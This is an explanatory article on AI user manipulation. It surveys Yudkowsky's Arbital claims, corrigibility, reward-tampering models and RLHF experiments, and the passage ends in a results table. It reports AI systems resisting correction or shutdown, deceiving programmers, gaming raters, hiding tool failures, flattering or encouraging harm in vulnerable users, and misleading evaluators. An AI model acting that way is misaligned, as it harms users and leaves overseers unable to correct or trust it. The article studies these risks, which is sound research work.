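# User manipulation: an AI's incentive to influence the people who instruct and rate it

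## What Yudkowsky's page claims

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In alignment research, user manipulation means an AI steering its users' or programmers' beliefs, wishes or instructions because doing so serves the AI's own goal. The term is the title of a very short article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote it for Arbital, a website of linked explanatory articles. *The Tree of AI Alignment on Arbital*, an outline of the site, lists the article among entries on shutting an AI down and on building one that accepts correction.

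Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* makes three claims in three sentences about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can reason and plan across most subjects, as people can. The broadest is that if anything an AGI wants involves steps that interact with its programmers or users, then by default it has "an instrumental incentive to optimize the programmers/users". An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps with something else, as people want money for what it buys. "Wants" means that the system ranks outcomes and picks actions by where it predicts they will lead, and implies nothing about feelings. To optimize a person is to push them toward whatever state best helps bring about the outcomes the system ranks highly, which might be a false belief or a wish that suits the system better.

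The other two claims apply this to particular cases. An AGI that wants to improve itself also wants its programmers not to interfere with the improvement. A "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs for its users, will predict greater success when they give it easier instructions. Yudkowsky qualifies all three claims with "by default" and adds that designers might avert the result in these two cases.

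That is the whole article, which is one paragraph long. It contains no proof or experiment, and it does not mention ratings or training on people's approval, although the argument extends to them easily. The article is undated, but it probably dates from about the same time as a companion article published on 31 March 2016. *User maximization* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the companion, describes its own point as a "sub-principle of avoiding user manipulation".

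Of the page's claims, the one about interference is argued for most fully elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Shutdown problem* that even a goal like bringing the user coffee implies avoiding shutdown, since a machine that is off can't bring coffee. Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives a similar example of an AI that collects stamps. If its operators altered it to collect bottle caps, there would be fewer stamps in the future, so the change is a loss by the AI's current goal. Now suppose the operators believe they built something else and would fix the error if they saw it. The AI could protect the stamps by keeping the operators from noticing, or by changing what they want until they think they meant it to collect stamps all along. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it does neither. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible system as one that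 cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentives to resist.

### When the instruction is a variable

The claim about easier instructions needs a step that the article leaves out. Read literally, the claim is only about a prediction, and a system could predict that easy jobs go better and still do whatever job it receives. The companion article supplies the missing step using "argmax", the mathematical operation of searching all the options and returning the one with the highest score. If designers tell an AI to take the argmax of a quantity that includes a user interaction, then in Yudkowsky's phrase they have "just told the AI to optimize the user". His example is an AI that picks its policy to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The incentive to influence the user arises when the formula treats those instructions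 as a variable rather than a constant.

For example, a user might ask for something hard, at which the AI would succeed 60% of the time. The AI could instead talk the user into an easier request, at which it would succeed 95% of the time.

| What the AI does | Chance of success, instruction fixed | Chance of success, instruction variable |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the hard request | 60% | 60% |
| Talks the user into the easier one | 0% | 95% |

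If the instruction is fixed, success means doing the hard thing, so an AI that talks the user out of it fails. But if the instruction is a variable, the AI succeeds by doing whatever the user ends up asking for, and changing the user's mind raises its chance of success from 60% to 95%. Even unreliable persuasion helps. If an attempt works with probability *q* and a failed attempt does no harm, the chance of success is 0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*), or 0.60 + 0.35*q*, which is more than 0.60 for any *q* above zero. For example, a one-in-ten chance of changing the user's mind raises the chance of success from 60% to 63.5%.

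Suppose the user notices the attempt with probability *d* and cancels the job, which counts as a failure. The score is then 0.60 + 0.35*q* − 0.60*d*, so the attempt raises the score only if *q* is more than about 1.7 times *d*. Of two systems with the same goal, only the more persuasive one may gain from the attempt. The qualifier "by default" therefore matters, because a watchful user can remove the incentive in a weak system, and the incentive can return as the system gets better at persuasion.

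If only the user's original request counts, the AI has no reason to talk the user into asking for less, but it does have a reason to interfere when the user reconsiders. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of fulfilling the request. A user who has honest second thoughts and cancels it reduces that chance to zero, so the AI benefits from preventing those second thoughts. If a designer wants users to be free to change their minds without the AI changing their minds for them, the formula has to distinguish between the two kinds of change.

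Designers also can't keep the user out of the AI's calculations entirely, because a useful assistant has to ask what people meant and tell them what a plan would do. Arbital's *List*, an outline of alignment problems, has an entry for this, "Reporting without programmer maximization", and leaves it as an open problem. Arbital's *Corrigibility* describes the aim as conveying a predicted result "without putting the user inside an unshielded argmax of maximally effective communication". An AI that chooses its wording by the effect it predicts on the reader is again treating the reader as a variable, even if its only goal is to get a plan approved.

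### Manipulation and deception

Nothing so far distinguishes manipulation from good advice. In the invented case, the score would also rise to 95% if the AI truthfully told the user that the hard request would probably fail and that the easier one would meet most of their needs.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from other influence by the means used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force, but he might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her feel guilty about hers. Manipulation in this sense bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning without compelling her. Yudkowsky's notion is wider because he defines the problem by the AI's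 goal, which determines how it influences people, and doesn't specify the means. Arbital's *Corrigibility* even counts coercing the programmers as manipulation, whereas Irving's case excludes coercion.

The wider notion is easier for engineers to use, because they can sometimes check whether a formula contains the user but would struggle to write "bypasses reasoning" as code. But it also covers influence that most people would welcome. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 essay, attributes the difficulty to human goals, which are partly unsettled and open to influence. There may therefore be no principled boundary between advice that changes someone's goals for the better and manipulation that changes them for the worse. The essay reviews the attempts at an exact definition that its author could think of and finds none that helps much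 with the technical problem.

Deception is easier to define, since it requires a false belief. Arbital's *Programmer deception*, much of it still in note form, gives a test for when an AI has a reason to deceive. The AI has one if the best outcome it can reach while its programmers believe something false ranks higher, by its own preferences, than the best it can reach while they believe the truth. For example, a team might mean to build a happiness maximizer but build a pleasure maximizer by mistake. If the team learns the truth, it will edit the goal, and there will be less pleasure later than if it had gone on believing that all was well. The incentive requires only that the AI choose actions by their consequences and have a working model of what its programmers think. It also makes good behaviour unreliable evidence that an AI is well made, because a badly made AI that was clever enough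 to hide the fact would behave the same way.

The test does not catch all manipulation. An AI could get its easier instruction by telling the user only true things, in a carefully chosen order and at a moment when the user is tired.

One might try to offset this incentive by adding a bonus to the AI's goal whenever its programmers believe true things. Arbital's writers answer that an AI maximizing such a bonus would do best to fill the universe with tiny "programmers" who repeatedly believe that even numbers are even, and that it would have to deceive a few real programmers to get there. This scenario depends on an unlimited bonus and a loose definition of "programmer". If the bonus were capped and tied to five named people, the tiny programmers would disappear, but true beliefs are easy to supply, and the five could learn any number of facts while staying wrong about the one that matters.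 Penalties have a similar weakness, which Arbital's writers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If the goal still favours a certain reaction from the operators, an AI penalized for "manipulation" will turn to the closest behaviour that produces the same reaction without meeting the definition. Arbital's *Corrigibility* therefore aims for an AI with no incentive to manipulate in the first place.

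### From formulas to ratings

The Arbital articles describe hypothetical designers who write down a goal, but developers of present-day language models mostly train the model instead. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things, receives a score called the reward, and changes to score higher next time. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into a score. This rule is simple for a game of chess, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings.

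Training now maximizes a quantity that includes a human reaction, which is the situation *User maximization* warns about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that a system optimized for approval, clicks or watch time could score well by manipulating people, whether or not its developers intended it. For example, a video service built to maximize engagement might do best by nudging viewers into a very long series, because people who have already spent hours on something are reluctant to drop it. The paper also describes how manipulation can arise without the kind of incentive Yudkowsky describes. Language models learn from human writing, some of which is manipulative, and can learn to produce the same behavior.

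RLHF also differs in an important way from Yudkowsky's picture, in which the AI itself does the maximizing, using a forecast of the user. In RLHF, the training process does the maximizing, and the resulting model may or may not make plans about people. Whether training actually produces manipulative behavior has to be tested by experiment. A rater can go wrong because a model exploits the rater's weaknesses or because the model's influence changes the rater. Feedback tampering begins with the second of these.

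### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, accepted much of this reasoning but denied that it describes the AI people are likely to build. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) proposes an "act-based" agent, which serves its overseer's short-term preferences instead of some distant goal. Those preferences include how the AI treats people, who want it to turn off when they press the button and don't want it to lie to them. Such an agent turns off because its overseer wants it to, without a delicate balancing of incentives.

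His concrete version is an approval-directed agent, which ranks each possible action by predicting how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did *a*?" In the invented case, talking the user into the easier request raises the chance of success to 95%, but a user who hears beforehand that the AI plans to wear down their resolve to make its own job easier will object. The plan scores badly because it is manipulative. In the terms of *User maximization*, the judge has become a constant, namely the user as they are before the persuasion. The result depends on that timing, because if the agent instead predicted how happy the user would be afterwards, a successfully persuaded user would give the plan the highest score.

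The reply also assumes that the agent predicts objections correctly. Christiano thinks this is the easy part, since working out whether a described plan would mislead someone takes less skill than devising a misleading plan. He reports that Yudkowsky had called this a very anthropocentric judgment of what is easy. Christiano expects prediction to improve as systems become more capable. He also argues that an agent with a roughly right idea of its overseer's wishes would help to correct the rest, so designers don't have to specify those wishes exactly. He acknowledges that the argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility is "not itself an adequate protection" where learning proves unreliable. The remedy he finds most plausible is adversarial training, which means deliberately looking for cases where the system fails and training on them.

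The dispute is therefore narrower than the one-paragraph article suggests. Christiano's agent is a real exception to "by default", and Yudkowsky's wording allows for it. They disagree about whether the exception would survive in a system much more capable than its overseers. Yudkowsky's worry, as Christiano presents it, is that an AI could look corrigible while it is weaker than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it re-examines. Neither man had a system on which to test this in 2017. MIRI's position had not changed much by 2025, judging by the title of its restatement that year, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*.

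*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) describes a later proposal, in which one group of entrants suggests replacing a ban on manipulation with three requirements: the AI obeys an instruction to shut down, the human stays vigilant enough to give that instruction when in danger, and the AI avoids risky activities that would end in disaster if it stopped halfway. This avoids having to define where advice ends and manipulation begins. An AI that lulls its user into missing a danger fails the vigilance requirement, even if everything it said was honest. Designers would still need a way to make sure the user stays alert.

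## Formal models of an agent that can influence its feedback

Several researchers have turned this argument into small mathematical models and worked out which behavior would score best. The models consist of a few squares on a grid or a handful of numbers, and involve no real people. The results therefore show which behavior an objective rewards, but not whether training would lead a real system to behave that way.

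### Rocks and diamonds

An RL agent's reward comes from a process with several parts, any of which the agent may be able to influence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "reward tampering" to mean improper influence on that process. An agent might rewrite the program that calculates its reward, interfere with the feedback that people use to train or update the program (feedback tampering), or give the program false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The term excludes most ordinary gaming, in which an agent finds and does something that the program scores too generously.

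Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to identify an agent's incentives, drawing an arrow from each thing to whatever it can affect. Designers want the agent to earn its reward along the path *action → state of the world → reward*. But if the agent can influence changes to its reward function while it is running, there is also the path *action → reward function → reward*. An agent can have an instrumental incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives everything the top score gains nothing by changing it, even if it can.

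Their running example is a gridworld, a simple board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area),

where *d* and *r* are each either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *d* should be +1 and *r* should be −1, but they start the wrong way round. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets both numbers correctly. Two other squares hold the numbers themselves, and stepping on one of these flips its sign.

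A standard RL agent judges a plan by the total reward it will receive, with each reward calculated by the reward function in force at the time. Its best plan is therefore to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect both.

One remedy is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by flipping *d*, because it still scores the predicted future with the old value. If its plans take into account that a corrected reward function would make it gather diamonds later, it rates being corrected as worse, so it walks around the user and keeps gathering rocks. Arbital's stamp collector protected its stamps for the same reason. If the agent instead plans as though it will always pursue its present goal, even if its reward function changes, it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

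Other designs let the agent plan for the correction. One agent learns the intended goal directly, treating what the user wants as a fact and the user's behavior as evidence about it. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user at once and then gathers diamonds. Another agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds and pursues them.

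Both designs still give the agent a reason to find out more about the user's wishes. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could extend to forceful interrogation. For the direct learner, designers must also specify how people's behavior relates to their wishes. They usually assume that people act more or less rationally toward their goals, which may not be true of a user whom the agent has misled. The agent with the hypothetical question may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

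The guarantees also rest on assumptions about the reward function. It must affect the world only through the agent's actions, or the agent might change the function to convince others that the agent will cooperate. It must score the state of the world, not later versions of the reward function. For the agent that takes its own later changes into account, the reward function must also contain no information about how the world works, or the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction. Direct learning needs similar assumptions about the user's feedback. These assumptions are easy to satisfy on a grid but harder in an office, where colleagues can read a user's instructions and act on them.

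The user in this gridworld is a square that always gives the right answer. The agent can avoid the user but cannot persuade them or look for someone who will give a more convenient answer.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an agent that can influence which goal it learns. A child asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child would score 10 by pursuing banking, which is the easier goal, and 1 by pursuing medicine. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking was supposed to help the child discover its goal, but the child can determine the goal by choosing whom to ask, so a child that maximizes its score asks the mother.

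Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it learns. They also mention an algorithm that is rewarded when a user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to give the user the password while nominally asking for it.

Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). The child accepts a guaranteed loss by both standards because asking the mother also determines which standard applies. The paper proves that every riggable process leads to this kind of sacrifice under some reassignment of its reward functions.

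A riggable process can also give the agent a reason not to ask at all. In a gridworld version, there is money one square north of the child and a stethoscope one square south, and each move costs 0.1. Until the child asks someone, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers. Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the child has learned this. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would score 0.7. Going straight to the money would score 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the move. The researchers' agents learned to go for the money without asking. Either parent would have given them a goal under which the money is worth nothing, so their true score was −0.1. An assistant that avoids a clarifying question because the answer would make its job harder behaves in much the same way, and it shares the preference for easy instructions that Yudkowsky described.

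Both problems disappear if the parents are sure to agree and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. The even mixture then matches what the child expects to hear, so the child gains nothing by not asking. Going straight to the money scores 4.9, while asking the father and acting on his answer scores 5.2 on average. The child also can't determine its goal by choosing whom to ask, because both parents would give the same answer, which was fixed beforehand. A learning process is uninfluenceable when the goal depends only on facts about the environment that are fixed in this way.

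Preventing the agent from shifting the average is a weaker safeguard. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal, so that it wants the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. The agent will still reverse the goal, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

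Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate the method with a goal written in an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that someone wrote an hour ago can't affect what it is, but an agent told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. Their method specifies the goal that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there. In the gridworld, the researchers defined the correct goal as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When both parents would say "doctor", the corrected agent went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

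According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance. But much of the appeal of corrigibility is that people can fix what they failed to foresee, and their ability to make those corrections also gives the agent something to influence.

### When preferences change

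The parents in the last example have fixed opinions, but real people change their minds, sometimes because of the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea and scores it at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at +100. Doing nothing earns 10 per step from the original Bob. If the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, the totals are:

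| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

After *n* steps, the total reward is 100(*n* − 2) for influencing Bob and 10*n* for doing nothing, so influence yields more from the third step onward. The original Bob would not want to be influenced, even for a future in which he had become a believer, while the converted Bob would want it even for a future in which he had recovered, so no policy is best by both standards.

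Even if the numbers are right, they may not show that converting Bob makes him better off. Carroll and colleagues argue that adding them up assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which is disputed. Letting the original Bob name a penalty large enough to cancel the later gains would not help, because the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the escalation would never end.

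In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but it gives her energy, and once she has energy she wants more nudges. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but no formula that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently.

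Influencing Bob increases total reward only from the third step, so a designer could remove the incentive by shortening the optimization horizon to two steps. A short horizon also keeps a system from learning any influence that takes longer to carry out. But it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A myopic system serves clickbait to a reader who still trusts it, because the loss of trust lies beyond its horizon. A longer horizon includes that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, it may also make it worthwhile to get viewers addicted, which takes many steps. For a simple case with two states of mind and a one-way change between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, provided the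 changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person could.

Designers could instead decide which version of the person should judge. The paper compares eight answers, using these examples and one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
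|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob, even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Makes Derek a poet; keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Never nudges Diana |
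| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers pick as correct | Designers may pick wrongly; can make Derek a poet |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible version, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Never nudges Diana |

The objectives that most reliably protect people from harmful influence also keep an AI from influencing them in ways that would help, such as encouraging someone to become more active. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this problem has no definitive answer, but they take some comfort in people's ability to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

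The paper likens standard RLHF to the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins a rater over with flattery or by hiding information can earn a high score. Christiano's approval-directed agent is closer to the myopic objective because the present user judges each action. Its advantage over a purely myopic system is that a user who hears about a plan to serve clickbait can object to the plan's later effects. But it would still defer to Bob if he were already a believer.

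### Telling manipulation from advice

If Bob's case and Diana's have the same mathematics, the difference between them must come from outside the model. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argues that it must come from an account of human values. He imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to look through the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to see everything, so the valet can influence the will in one grandnephew's favour by putting flattering pictures of him on top.

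A ban on such tricks would deal with that case, but not with one where the billionaire has only vague ideas about charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could lead him to care most about administrative costs, health, or animals, and any of these would fit his existing values. Armstrong concludes that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an enjoyable hour of conversation, no list of forbidden methods would be complete. One would have to judge the influence by what the person ends up valuing. An AI that could make that judgment would already have solved most of the problem of working out what people value.

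Christiano replied that one can instead ask what the AI is trying to achieve. He would not want an AI to choose its actions to change his values without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. If he asks about its purpose and gets an honest answer, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions are likely to turn up inconsistencies, and the AI has to build an ever more elaborate deception, which is a more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that a true statement can also mislead, as when the valet says that he is helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

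Another commenter described a case that Christiano's test would miss. An honest AI with a slightly skewed understanding of moral philosophy openly offers the user arguments for some new value, and the user accepts them. Questioning would reveal nothing wrong, because the AI has no hidden purpose. This hardly counts as user manipulation in Yudkowsky's sense, but the user still ends up with a mistaken value. The commenter also asked whether the AI should answer to the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the current user, so the standard can change as the AI persuades the user. He considered this a real but less urgent problem, and thought that changes such as compulsory schooling might have altered people's values without their endorsement more than AI will.

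In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes examines several ways to formally distinguish manipulation from other influence. One compares what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, which is close to how Carroll and colleagues define influence. Byrnes objects that even a plain fact can change what someone wants, so an AI that avoided all such changes could not inform anyone. Another makes the AI indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. He finds this close to ordinary intuition, but he wants AI to explain difficult and unfamiliar truths, and he doubts it could do that without caring whether the listener understood. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that tries to change one will also affect the other. Limiting the size of the AI's effects doesn't help either, because good advice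 can change a person's goals as much as manipulation can.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied to Byrnes that it may be easier to work with the idea of a legitimate change of mind. People trust some of their future opinions and distrust others. For example, someone might refuse to try heroin because they predict that they would enjoy it and want more. On Demski's account, a change is legitimate if the person would now defer to the opinion it produces. He admits that this mostly supplies a term, and he expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. Still, it suggests how Diana might differ from Bob. On the couch, she may already trust the judgment of her energetic self, while Bob does not trust the believer he would become. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot represent that difference directly, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and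 not the changes of mind that follow.

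## Training experiments: does rewarding approval produce manipulation?

In a formal model, someone lists every option and works out which scores best. In training, the system tries only a limited range of behavior, and the algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely. The system may therefore never try a way of influencing people that would score well.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish between a recommender system's incentive to influence users and its actual behavior. Recommender systems are the programs that choose what a media site shows each visitor. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system could earn more reward by influencing a user's opinions. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world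 where recommendations couldn't change opinions. A system can exploit tampering only if it is learnable, but may never learn to do so.

The researchers then trained a system on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, it recommended 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. Seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the system inferred their politics, mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and later got more clicks on left-wing ones. It tampered with every user except the centrist.

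The simulation is weak evidence about ordinary training, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users and chose a simple algorithm that provably converges on the best strategy. The deep-learning versions that suit large commercial systems have no such guarantee. Language models can also fail to find a loophole during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of RL on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

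### Does training make a model want reward?

Even if training produces behavior that people reward, the model need not want their approval. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. A robot that cares about clearing trash might even avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead.

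Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task. Training should therefore favor reward-seeking over time, unless reward matches success at the task perfectly, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which action its rater will score highest. Turner also acknowledged that he had not analyzed RL that starts from a trained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and raters.

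Manipulation doesn't depend on who is right. A model could learn flattery as a habit, as the robot learned to pick up trash, without any goal that involves approval. But a habit is likely to appear mainly in situations that resemble training, whereas a model that aims at approval could look for new ways to get it.

More recent evidence favors Christiano's side. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 at several points during an RL run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Comparing the copies showed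 which authority the model followed, and it followed the grader more as RL went on. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The honesty of the version from late in the run depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

The method doesn't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues approval as a means to something else. Turner's claim was about the first kind of motive, so it could still be true despite this result. But when the grader is a person, any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader has a use for manipulation, whatever its motive.

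### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. Their algorithm, a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down, which companies can collect from users for free.

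| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

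The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues because, with this algorithm, new behavior arises only through random variation in the model's replies, and the replies that users rated highest often went against the model's safety training.

In the booking setting, users couldn't see that the tool had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as though the tool had worked. It also learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This last behavior is close to Yudkowsky's prediction about easier instructions, because the model couldn't make the booking and instead tried to get the user to drop the request.

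At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers then made most users prefer sound advice, leaving as few as 2% who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background information written by another language model, and it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Tailoring replies this way earns the most reward. In a simplified example with 100 users, where a reply scores 1 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise, always giving sound advice scores 98, always encouraging harm scores 2, and tailoring the reply to the user scores 100. The model learned to do this even though it gains only two points over always giving sound advice. The background information originally implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on this.

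Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often stayed the same even when all users had rewarded harmful replies, and the differences disappeared when only 2% had. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behavior. The researchers also mixed conventional safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

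Another remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model being trained stopped claiming false success and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Arbital calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, quite often proposed to deceive users for their own good, and rarely expressed a plainly harmful motive. This fits Turner's view that training can produce manipulative behavior without the model explicitly pursuing reward, but a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what causes its answers.

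The researchers call all this "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person, such as a change in values. Their model mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had, although the researchers acknowledge that the same mathematics could describe either case. The advice setting comes closest to tampering. There, the model influences what the user does, and the user's enjoyment of the harmful activity raises the ratings later in the conversation. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic.

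No real person took part in the training. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the 2% result requires only a few real users to reward harmful replies. That is a good reason to think the behavior could arise outside a simulation, but it doesn't show how often it would. The models were also small, even by 2024 standards. The same problem appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction that longer horizons make more kinds of influence worthwhile.

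### Misleading human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained models. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check whether the answers and programs people approved were correct.

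They trained the reading model in two ways, using either general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, or people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. Training barely improved correctness in any version of the experiment, but approval rose and evaluators made more mistakes:

| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, task-specific judgments | Programming |
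|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted (false positives) | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

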